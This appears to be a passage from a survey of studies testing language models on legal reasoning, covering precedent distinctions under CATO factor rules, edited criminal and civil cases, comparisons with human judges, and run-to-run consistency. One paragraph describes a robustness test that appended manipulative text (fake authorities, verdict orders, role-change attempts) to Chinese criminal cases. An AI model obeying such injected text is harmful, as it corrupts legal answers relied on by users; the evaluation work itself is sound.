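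Nobody appears to have repeated the three-ply tests on models released in 2026, so the rates above are weak evidence of how often current models make these mistakes. Newer models still hallucinate in longer legal tasks. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents doing legal work, the best system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, hallucinated at least once in 89% of its runs. But a single error was enough for a run to count, and the agents had far more to do than compare three short lists.

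## Language models identifying significant distinctions, October 2025

A lawyer can find a real distinction between two cases and still lose the argument, because the other side may have a good response. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, posted in October 2025 and published in March 2026, Li Zhang, Matthias Grabmair, Morgan Gray and Kevin Ashley tested whether models could tell which distinctions have such a response. The three-ply tests did not measure this. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if a lawyer can emphasize it and the opponent cannot downplay it, and they wrote exact rules for both moves so that a program could compute the correct answers.

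### Strong support, weak support and blocking

The rules use a version of CATO's factor hierarchy, in which 26 factors support 11 intermediate concerns and five issues. Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak. A path from a factor to a concern is weak if any link along it is weak, and strong otherwise.

Weak support for a concern fails if the case also contains a factor for the other side with a strong path to that concern. A factor gives a concern "effective support" if its path is strong, or if its path is weak and no such factor blocks it.

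Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent won and had a helpful factor that the current plaintiff lacks. For each concern that factor supports, the current plaintiff's lawyer can downplay the difference if the current plaintiff has another factor that effectively supports the same concern. Otherwise, the defendant's lawyer can emphasize the difference.

For any single concern, exactly one of these moves is available. But a factor usually supports several concerns and issues, so one lawyer may be able to emphasize a distinction on one of them while the opposing lawyer downplays it on another. A single successful downplay is enough to make the distinction not significant.

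When *Bryce* is cited in *Mason*, for example, the distillery's lawyer can emphasize that Mason had no express agreement, but Mason's lawyer can again point to Mason's security measures, so the distinction is not significant. Zhang and colleagues, unlike Wyner and Bench-Capon, let a factor serve as a substitute even if the precedent also has it.

### An example with F6, F19 and F23

The paper's example has two invented companies, each suing a former employee. Company A, in the current case, had no security measures, which is F19(d). Company B, which won the precedent case, had taken extensive security measures, F6(p), but had also waived confidentiality, F23(d).

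F6 and F19 are distinctions because each makes Company A's case weaker than Company B's. F23 is not a distinction, since it weakened Company B's case and is absent from Company A's.

The concern is again efforts to maintain secrecy. F6 and F19 have strong paths to it, and F23 has a weak one. F6 is significant because Company A has nothing else to show that it tried to keep the information secret.

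Assessing F19 takes one more step. Company A's lawyer could argue that Company B was also careless, since it waived confidentiality (F23), and still won. But Company B's security measures block the weak support from F23, so the argument fails and F19 is also significant.

If we remove F6 from the precedent, nothing blocks F23 any more. Company A's lawyer can then downplay F19, and the cases have no significant distinctions left. Removing a fact from the precedent therefore changes whether F19, a fact in the current case, is a significant distinction. A model can get this right only if it checks for blocking.

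In the example, Company B took security measures and Company A didn't. F6 and F19 describe this one difference from two sides. A lawyer would make the point once, but the rules count it as two significant distinctions, and an answer that lists only one is wrong.

### Three tasks and six models

Zhang and colleagues divided the work into three tasks. In task 1, the model lists all the distinctions between two cases. In task 2, it analyzes one given distinction. In task 3, it lists all the significant distinctions.

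A program generated 253 items for each task by sampling four CATO factors for the current case and four for the precedent, chosen so that situations such as blocking and downplaying would come up. For tasks 2 and 3, the prompt contained the whole hierarchy in Mermaid, a text format for diagrams, along with definitions, step-by-step instructions and a worked example. A second program, the solver, applied the rules to find the correct answers. A list of distinctions counted as correct only if it matched the solver's exactly.

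Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The sixth, a version of Qwen3, answers without them. The table also shows how many thinking tokens (word fragments of intermediate text) each reasoning model used per item.

| Model | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy | Task 3 accuracy | Task 1 tokens | Task 2 tokens | Task 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
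| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% | 487 | 3,189 | 7,025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% | 929 | 2,974 | 7,019 |
| Qwen3-thinking | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% | 2,011 | 9,596 | 15,678 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% | 357 | 1,642 | 3,943 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% | 655 | 5,145 | 15,262 |
| Qwen3-non-thinking | 100% | 30.04% | 0% | – | – | – |

No model made a mistake on task 1, although law students often get this step wrong. The models had an easier job because the input stated which side each factor favored and the prompt explained how to use that information.

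The two Qwen3 models perform very differently on task 2. They are separately trained versions, not one model with reasoning turned on and off, but the gap is still good evidence that intermediate reasoning helps with this kind of problem.

The temperature settings may have lowered some scores. Zhang and colleagues ran most of the models at a temperature of 0.3, which they chose based on results from other reasoning tests. A lower temperature makes a model's choice of words less random. The recommended values were 0.6 for Qwen3-thinking and 1.0 for gpt-oss-120b.

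### Definitions that don't match

In the paper's main text, task 2 requires two true-or-false answers, one about emphasizing and one about downplaying, and both must be right. The published prompt, however, requires only one, on whether the distinction is significant.

Random guessing would score about 25% if the scores count pairs, but 50% if they count single answers, so Qwen3-non-thinking's 30.04% is either slightly above chance or far below it. If they count single answers, reversing every one of Qwen3-non-thinking's answers would score 69.96%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each answer was correct, so the score from always giving the same answer can't be calculated.

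The prompts also define emphasizing and downplaying differently from the main text. Under the prompts, a lawyer can use a distinction only on concerns that the distinction itself effectively supports. The main text doesn't include this condition.

Suppose a plaintiff won a precedent with F6 alone, and the current plaintiff has F6 but also waived confidentiality (F23). F23 is a distinction, but in the current case F6 blocks F23's weak support for the concern about secrecy. The defendant's lawyer therefore can't emphasize F23 on that concern under the prompts, but can under the main text, because nothing in the precedent supports the defendant on that concern.

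A third difference is probably harmless. The main text defines both moves only for plaintiff factors found in the precedent, with substitutes drawn from the current case. The prompts use the wording "the other case", which also covers factors like F19 that are found in the current case. The worked example follows this broader wording.

According to the paper, the solver applied the rules in the main text. If that is literally true, a model could follow its prompt perfectly and still be marked wrong on some items. The solver's code may have matched the prompts instead, but the paper doesn't make this clear or state how many items would be affected.

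### Did accuracy collapse on task 3?

Zhang and colleagues call the drop from task 2 to task 3 a collapse. Some drop was inevitable, because task 2 asks about one distinction and task 3 requires a correct decision about every distinction in the item. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of four independent decisions will get all four right only 66% of the time.

The next table applies this calculation to each model's accuracy on task 2, assuming four distinctions per item, as in the one task 3 item that the paper discusses in detail. If the factors had been drawn completely at random from CATO's 26, items would average about 3.4 distinctions.

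| Model | Task 2 accuracy | Predicted task 3 accuracy | Actual task 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 72% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 54% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3-thinking | 78.66% | 38% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 35% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 18% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3-non-thinking | 30.04% | 1% | 0% |

This is only an illustration. It assumes that the distinctions in the two tasks are equally hard and that a mistake on one distinction doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. It also treats the task 2 score as the chance of judging one distinction correctly.

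Compounding errors explain nearly all of the drop for Qwen3-thinking. They also explain Qwen3-non-thinking's score of zero, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a complete failure, because its predicted score was only about two correct answers in 253.

They don't explain GPT-5's result. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and even if every item had eight, GPT-5 should have scored about 52%. If its mistakes clustered in the same items, more items would have no mistakes, and the gap between its expected and actual scores would be larger.

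Either something about task 3 was especially hard for GPT-5, or its task 2 items were easier. GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost the same number of task 3 items right (59, 57 and 55), although their accuracy on task 2 ranged from 77% to 92%. A mismatch between the prompts and the solver could produce this pattern, because every model would be marked wrong on the same items however well it reasoned. If that is the cause, the answers marked wrong should often be identical across models. The published results don't include this comparison.

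Exact matching also doesn't show how close an answer was. In the item the paper discusses, the defendant won the precedent, and gpt-oss-120b correctly found all four distinctions. One was that only the current case involved identical products, F18(p). It supports two issues: whether the defendant used the information and whether the defendant obtained it by improper means. The model labeled F18 significant because the precedent's plaintiff had nothing comparable on either issue.

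The model had missed a path in the graph. The defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques, F22(p), which strongly support a finding of improper means. The current defendant's lawyer can therefore argue that the earlier plaintiff also had evidence of improper means and still lost. That downplays F18, so F18 is not a significant distinction. Missing this one path made the whole answer wrong, and the model scored zero, as would a model that had listed factors at random. Reporting the share of distinctions that each model judged correctly would have shown the difference between them.

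### Do models think longer when they are wrong?

The paper's title refers to its other main finding, that models "consistently" used more thinking tokens on wrong answers than on correct ones.

| Model | Task 2, correct | Task 2, wrong | Difference | Task 3, correct | Task 3, wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,081 | 4,456 | +45% | 6,126 | 7,355 | +20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 | 1,865 | +19% | 3,607 | 4,077 | +13% |
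| Qwen3-thinking | 9,246 | 10,872 | +18% | 15,393 | 16,134 | +5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 | 5,250 | +3% | 15,263 | 15,290 | +0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 | 2,951 | −1% | 7,371 | 6,896 | −6% |

"Consistently" is too strong, because on both tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens when it was wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used almost the same number whether it was right or wrong. The largest difference, 45% for GPT-5, is based on only 20 wrong answers, so a few very long ones could account for much of it.

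Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may get stuck in unproductive loops. This is possible, but harder items could cause both the extra thinking and the mistakes, because an item with more distinctions takes longer to work through and gives a model more chances to make an error.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy item and gets 95% right, but uses 4,000 on each hard item and gets 70% right. Its wrong answers will average about 30% more tokens than its correct ones, even though thinking longer never made it less likely to be right.

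Researchers have to compare attempts at the same problem to separate the two explanations. Wang (2026) did this in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, using data that others had released on six reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, attempting three kinds of puzzle. On visual puzzles and questions that test intuition, failed attempts were still longer after Wang controlled for the puzzle. For the intuition questions, the estimate implies that correct attempts were about 28% shorter.

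On puzzles about relations between things, the models' correct attempts were longer when Wang analyzed the models alone, but their failed attempts were again longer when the analysis included people's attempts at the same puzzles. Each model made only five to eight errors, so neither estimate is very reliable. The data also contained just one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so Wang was comparing different models on the same puzzle. A model that is both brief and accurate could produce the pattern of longer failed attempts without any model having thought too long.

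He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, avoided this problem by having small Qwen3 models each answer the same math question many times. Reasoning length mattered mainly for questions that a model got right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. On these, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at any length.

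Difficulty and overlong reasoning therefore probably both contribute to the legal results, but averages over different items don't show how much each matters. Running each of the 253 items many times on one model would measure this.

Reasoning length is also a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong. On four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong answer had 1.33 to 4.79 times as much reasoning as the median correct one, but the lengths for correct and wrong answers overlapped substantially.

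The paper's comparison between models is better supported. Qwen3-thinking used three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on task 2 and was less accurate. Newer models differ even more: on the interactive visual puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved only 32% of the tasks. But these comparisons don't show that a given model would do better by thinking less. In the item with identical products, Qwen3-thinking's long, repetitive reasoning was more accurate than gpt-oss-120b's short reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that more deliberation may be necessary for problems of this kind.

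### Following rules on a graph

A model can't answer by copying from known cases, because the program generated every pair and the input has no company names, products or story that a model could recognize from a published opinion. Repeating the precedent's winner doesn't help either, because the correct answer to task 3 is a list of factors. The copying program from the first section could at most copy the answer to the worked example in the prompt.

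Zhang and colleagues argue that this exposes a weakness that ordinary legal tasks may hide. Given a written case from a familiar area of law, a model might adapt a similar argument from its training data or a database without being able to work out the hierarchy itself.

They may be right, but the study doesn't test this. A model that loses track of a link in a 42-node diagram might instead do better when the same facts appear in a story, because it can use general knowledge about the world. Comparing the two would require writing out the same cases in prose and asking for the same distinctions.

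The tasks also leave out most of what makes distinguishing difficult for lawyers. The input already lists which factors are present and which side each one favors, and the diagram marks which links are strong. The model only has to apply explicit rules to a graph, which the solver does perfectly. The task resembles a logic puzzle more than legal practice, which weakens Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that models may do badly because their training focused on math and logic.

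In the error about identical products (F18), the model misread the graph, but its conclusion would be defensible in court. The current plaintiff's lawyer could answer that identical products suggest the defendant actually used the information, which invasive techniques alone do not. A judge might well find this convincing and treat F18 as an important difference. Under the rules, however, the argument is irrelevant because the defendant needs to downplay F18 on only one issue.

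Whether a distinction is significant under these rules also doesn't determine whether a precedent binds. In the result model, any distinction leaves the court free to depart from the precedent, even one that the opponent can easily downplay. In the reason model, some distinctions don't free the court, but which ones depends on the earlier court's rule, not on whether another factor supports the same concern. A language model with a perfect score on task 3 could therefore still be wrong about which cases are forced.

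The paper also has no human scores, so its results don't show how models compare with people. Law students or practicing lawyers might do badly too if they had to trace every path by hand and got no credit for a nearly correct list.

All six models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the three tasks. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, October 2026) instead studies how small models represent factors internally. Current models are much better at following long chains of explicit rules, so they would probably score well above 34% on task 3, unless the prompts are in fact inconsistent with the solver.

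## Fact changes that should and should not alter the outcome, 2025–2026

The three-ply and distinction tests gave models lists of factors, but lawyers and judges work from written facts. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore edited written cases, making changes that should alter the outcome, changes that should not, or both.

### Edited criminal cases from China

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, averaging about 135 Chinese characters. Each pair has an original and an edited version. The model must list every article of China's Criminal Law that applies, and the data record whether the edit should change that list. The answers come from statutes rather than precedents.

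Some pairs combine several edits. In one, a bribery case gains an intermediary, a benefit and a suspect who surrenders. The surrender brings in Article 67, so the correct list changes. A wrong answer might result from failing to account for the surrender or from the added intermediary, and this pair alone can't show which.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for each kind of edit, where f(x) is the model's answer to case x:

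- Invariance is the share of label-preserving pairs for which f(edited) = f(original).
- Change alignment is the share of label-changing pairs for which f(edited) ≠ f(original).

The alignment formula gives credit for any change in the answer, right or wrong. A model that responded to the surrender by switching its answer from bribery to drug trafficking would get full credit. Chen and colleagues say elsewhere that the new answer should match the new correct list, but the formula doesn't check this. A model that never gave the same answer twice would score 1 on alignment and 0 on invariance, so neither score is very informative without the other.

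| System | Change alignment | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 with a reasoning prompt | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| LexGuard | 0.84 | 0.26 |

Chen and colleagues built LexGuard on GPT-5.2. Language models first translate the statutes into logical conditions. Models in two roles, prosecution and defense, then extract facts and propose articles. Finally, a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, rejects any article whose conditions the facts don't meet.

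An appendix defines alignment differently, as the average score against the correct list on pairs where the edit should change the answer. The numbers fit this definition. For all four systems, the overall score is almost exactly 61.5% of the alignment score plus 38.5% of a third score, labeled "statute correctness". In a published breakdown, about 60% of the edits should change the answer, so the third score is probably the average for the edits that should not. If so, GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 and LexGuard 0.77 on ordinary edits that should make no difference, both only slightly below their alignment scores.

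That breakdown covers just 296 pairs. Its average matches LexGuard's overall score, so these results seem to come from those pairs, not all 8,000.

The invariance scores of 0.06 and 0.26 come from a test in which Chen and colleagues appended manipulative text, rather than irrelevant facts, to longer, real cases. The text consisted of invented legal authorities, orders to reach a certain verdict, attempts to change the model's role, and imitations of the expected output. Changing an answer because of such text is a serious security problem, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can tell a relevant fact from an irrelevant one.

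The scoring is also strict, because these cases have about five applicable articles each and adding or dropping a single one counts as a change. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 got the whole list right in about 2% of the cases before the manipulation. Lists this unreliable might well differ between two runs on the same text, but Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison of repeated runs.

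### Changing the precedent and the defendant's character

Experiments designed for human judges separate the two kinds of change more cleanly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal is based on a real one and concerns a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia by supplying the army that committed them. The legal question is whether his aid had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

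Two changes produce four versions of the case. Half include the decision *Šainović*, which holds that specific direction is not required, so the conviction should stand. The other half include *Vasiljević*, which holds that it is required, so the court should reverse. The defendant is also either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. This second change should not affect the outcome, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's state of mind.

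Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. They mostly report differences between groups, but the rates can be calculated from those differences and the published effect sizes.

| Precedent favors | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
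| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Switching to the precedent that favored reversal lowered GPT-4o's rate from 98% to 76% and the students' rate from 92% to 60%. The judges' rate rose from 65% to 86%, the wrong direction. The largest gap between GPT-4o and the judges is in the first row, with an effect size (Cohen's h, a standardized difference between two proportions) of 1.77, where 0.8 counts as large. The defendant's character changed GPT-4o's rate by six percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

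GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs in which the precedent favored reversal, so Posner and Saran are generous in concluding that it applies precedent correctly.

The evidence against the judges is also thin. The rates imply that the 40% in the first row is four judges out of ten, and that only eight of the 31 judges in the experiment voted to reverse. Spamann and Klöhn found that three judges voted to reverse although their written reasons suggested they meant to uphold the conviction. Only two of the eight reversals fall outside the first row, so at least one of these apparent mistakes contributed to the 40%.

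Newer models follow the precedent much more closely. Across the four versions, Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by 58 to 60. A model that followed the precedent in every run would differ from the students' rates by 35 points and from the judges' by 58. Of 14 reruns with various models and settings, 13 showed a precedent effect in the expected direction. The exception was GPT-4.1 at one of its two temperature settings.

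Some of the newer models did respond to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it received summaries of the longest documents, but they also report that the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

They also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it still didn't, and the effect of the precedent disappeared. When they asked it to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character made a significant difference, which they describe as acting more like a human judge. But GPT-4o was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

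### A car accident under a rule and a standard

War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026) used an ordinary car accident in *Silicon Formalism*. They gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had tested on 61 federal judges. A driver and a passenger who live in the same state have an accident in another state, and the badly injured passenger sues. A court has set her damages for pain, disfigurement and similar harm at $750,000. Kansas law at the time would cap them at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

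Three things vary:

- The case is before a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a fixed rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann take this to be the state where both parties lived.
- The accident happens in Kansas and the parties live in Nebraska, or the reverse.
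- Either the plaintiff or the defendant is the more sympathetic party.

Changing the court reverses the correct answer, and so does swapping Kansas and Nebraska. Changing who is sympathetic should have no effect.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions. Only 52% of the judges did. The next table shows the judges' results by version.

| Court | Accident in | Correct result | Sympathetic plaintiff | Sympathetic defendant |
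|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Cap | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | No cap | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Kansas | No cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Cap | 18% | 33% |

The gap between GPT-5 and the judges, measured by Cohen's h, ranges from 1.05 to 2.26 in six of the eight versions and is zero in the other two. The judges' overall rate of 52% is low partly because more judges happened to get the versions with poor results. Giving each version equal weight raises the rate to 61%.

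The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since only 31% applied it although it was the correct result for 46%. Posner and Saran report that sympathy did not influence the judges, but the data can't establish this. The judges were 21 percentage points more likely to apply the cap when the defendant was sympathetic, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 52 points.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%. GPT-4.1 was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming, so it apparently applied the law of the parties' home state every time. It would have scored 100% if the experiment had included only the South Dakota court.

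### Precedents that each side could distinguish

In the South Dakota versions, the lawyers' arguments turn partly on whether earlier decisions are distinguishable. One side cites two cases from the state's supreme court:

- In *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter*, a South Dakotan fell from the steps of a South Dakota company's bus in Missouri. The court applied South Dakota law.
- In *Selle v. Pierce*, one Nebraskan sued another over a defamatory letter mailed to South Dakota. The court applied Nebraska law.

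Both decisions favor the law of the parties' shared home state. The other side argues that the wrongs or injuries in those cases were spread across several states, whereas the car accident and resulting injuries occurred in only one. This distinction fits *Selle* better than *Chambers*, because the plaintiff in *Chambers* was also injured in a single place.

The same side relies on *Peters*, in which a Hawaii court applied Hawaii law instead of the law of the parties' home state. One reason was that the parties had taken out their insurance policy through a car rental company in Hawaii, so the insurer would have assumed that Hawaii law governed any claim.

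In the GPT-5 opinion that Posner and Saran reproduce, the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska. The opinion follows *Chambers* and *Selle* and calls *Peters* "distinguishable and not controlling". *Peters* is indeed not controlling, because a Hawaii decision doesn't bind a South Dakota court, but the opinion identifies no difference between the cases. A human judge given a version with the same locations noted that the car had been rented in Kansas and chose Kansas law partly for that reason. That kind of fact mattered in *Peters*, so an opinion that calls *Peters* distinguishable should explain why the rental doesn't count.

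Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate in every run. By CATO's standards, however, this opinion claims to draw a distinction but does not draw one, and a score based only on outcomes would not show that.

### Should judges or the law set the standard?

Klerman and Spamann count every departure from the legally correct answer as an error. By that standard, GPT-5 made no errors and the judges made many.

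Posner and Saran doubt that this is the right standard. Legal realists argue that judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust or harmful result, and that the public accepts the law more readily because they do. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down damages caps of this kind, so the judges who avoided the cap were not eccentric. If realism is right, a model that never departs from the rules lacks something that a good judge needs.

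In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals. It decided much as the students did, so anyone who thinks it was better than the professionals must think the students were better too, which Posner and Saran find implausible.

This argument is weak because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent to a set of documents but worse at the rest of a judge's job. The students also resembled GPT-4o only in their decisions. Their explanations mentioned policy 63% of the time and the judges' did 16% of the time, but none of GPT-4o's did.

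A study of bail decisions in New York, which Posner and Saran also discuss, can support either side. State law told judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an algorithm that predicted this could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because they also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. Someone who treats the law as the standard would say that the judges disobeyed the statute, while a realist could say that they were making up for its defects.

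The right standard for a test based on changed facts depends on whether the law settles the case. Wyoming's rule does, so the judges' answers that didn't follow it were errors, unless judges may ignore a clear rule. On average, 77% of their answers across the four Wyoming versions followed the rule.

South Dakota's standard gives courts more discretion. In the legal summary it comes from, the shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and Posner and Saran are not convinced that a court would be wrong to choose the state where the accident happened. These versions are therefore closer to open cases, and GPT-5's perfect score on them means it always chose the more conventional of two defensible answers. The war crimes appeal is similar because its precedents were persuasive but not binding, so a judge could disagree with them without making a legal mistake.

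### Running the same case more than once

GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version of the accident case, so the differences between versions must come from the edits. GPT-4o was less consistent in the war crimes appeal, where a single run could be misleading.

When given the precedent that favored reversal, GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction in 80% of runs and the unsympathetic defendant's in 72%. If a tester ran each version only once and the runs were independent, the two answers would differ 37% of the time (0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72). Two runs of the sympathetic version alone would differ 32% of the time, so the tester might mistake random variation for evidence that sympathy often sways GPT-4o.

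If the tester keeps the sympathetic defendant and swaps the precedent, GPT-4o's rate rises from 80% to 100%, so single runs of the two versions would differ only 20% of the time. Judged by single runs, the irrelevant edit would seem to matter more than the relevant one, although it shifted the rate by 8 points, compared with 20 for the precedent.

Hard questions make this inconsistency worse. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in each of a set of legal disputes. According to Posner and Saran's summary, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even at a temperature of 0, the least random setting.

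The disputes came from US appeals court decisions in which at least one judge dissented. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) reuse some of these disputes and add recent split decisions from England and Ireland to study how models respond to competing arguments. They point out that such questions have no uncontroversial correct answer, since competent judges disagreed about them. A tester therefore can't mark a model wrong for favoring either party, or even for favoring a different party on each run.

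If the tester adds a fact to one of these disputes, a model whose answers already vary between the parties will often change its answer whether or not the new fact influenced it. To measure the fact's influence, the tester has to run both the original and the edited version many times and compare how often each party wins. Without repeated runs on the original, nobody can tell how many of GPT-5.2's changed lists in Chen and colleagues' test were due to the manipulative text.

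GPT-5's consistency suggests that newer models may need fewer repetitions, at least for questions with a fairly clear answer. It doesn't show that they are stable on questions that divide appeals courts.

### Changing the legal authority while the facts stay the same

A model that names the right law may not have used it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven openly available models by keeping the facts fixed and changing the legal authority in the question. For example, they asked whether a set of events violated the right to private life, and then whether the same events violated the ban on torture.

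On this pair of human rights questions, the verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model. As a control, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the original question without changing its meaning, and 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts still changed. The new authority therefore had some effect beyond that of rewording, but a fair share of the changes would probably have happened without it. This control can't separate sensitivity to wording from variation between identical runs.

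An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same events might violate both rights or neither. The clearest result comes from a test on nondisclosure agreements, which had 12 cases where the two questions have opposite answers. The models should have changed their verdicts in all 12 cases but did so in six to eight.

In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent in a court opinion with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answer in 0% to 21.7% of cases. They treat this as low dependence on the precedent, but note that the rest of the text may already contain what the model needs. If so, replacing the name should not change the answer, and only the models that never changed theirs handled the edit correctly.

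### Irrelevant padding and missing questions

People who represent themselves in court often bury the important facts among unimportant ones. Lou and Shin (2026) imitated this in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, using 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They placed each question between two blocks of 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery, which can't affect the answer.

Accuracy generally fell for the three small OpenAI models tested, and their ranking changed. Line breaks were also removed from the padded questions so that the layout would not reveal where the question began, which may explain part of the drop. With 100 questions, a change of a few percentage points could also be due to chance.

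In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) deleted the question, which the model needs, and showed only the four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Across three sets of law questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 65.4% without the question and 87.3% with it. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 59.8% without it and 77.6% with it. On medical questions with only the options shown, Gemini scored 52.2% and GPT-OSS scored 48.3%.

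Molfetta and colleagues believe that patterns in the answer options reveal the correct one. The questions come from MMLU, a widely used public benchmark, so the models may also have memorized some of them. Either way, the models could not have compared any facts, because they were given none. Pairs of edited cases remove this advantage if both versions have the same answer options but different correct answers.

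## Recognizing factors in prose and inside models, 2023–2026

A model reading a written case has to notice the important facts before it can compare them with the facts of a precedent. Suppose the precedents are *Mason* and *Tavern*, the invented case that a defendant won because the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret. The current case is *Mason* with one added sentence: "Over the winter he taught the recipe to a supper club." That sentence adds factor F10, disclosure to outsiders, so the defendant must win.

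A model that wrongly answers "plaintiff" may have misread the case, missing that the supper club counts as outsiders (F10), or it may have recognized F10 but reasoned badly and followed the wrong precedent. To tell these errors apart, a tester can ask the model which factors are present or give it the same case as a list of factors. If the model answers correctly from the list but not from the prose, it probably misread the prose.

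Small errors compound, as they do with lists of distinctions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of recognizing each factor, it would find all six in this case only 53% of the time.

### From sentences to factors

*Mason* shows why factors are hard to recognize in prose. *Utilizing Vector Space Models for Identifying Legal Factors from Text* (Falakmasir and Ashley, 2017) lists the sentences in the opinion that justify its factors. The sentences for F6, security measures, are about bartenders and the back of the restaurant, and none contains the word "security".

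Falakmasir and Ashley trained programs to identify CATO's factors from the words in 172 hand-coded trade secret opinions. The best ones averaged 0.59 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a program misses factors or reports false ones. One of them, which used only verbs and short verb sequences, scored 0.83 on the security measures factor. But the verbs it relied on most included "hinged", "snap" and "sold", which seem to reflect the details of particular disputes more than the precautions a company took. It scored zero on factor F19 (no security measures) because it missed all ten test cases.

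### Labeling sentences about police stops

Language models can work from written definitions, so they need far fewer coded examples. In 2023, Gray, Savelka and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on court opinions about drivers whom police had detained on suspicion of drug trafficking (*Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*). The legal question is whether the officer had reasonable suspicion, and 18 factors bear on it, such as nervous behavior and unusual travel plans. The prompt included nearly all of the guidelines written for human annotators.

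A legal expert's labels served as the standard. The last column of the table shows the number of factors that both annotators found in a case, divided by the number that at least one found.

| Annotator | Same label as expert | Cohen's kappa | Overlap in factors per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Law students alone | 91% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Law students with GPT-4's suggestions | 90% | 0.57 | 0.79 |

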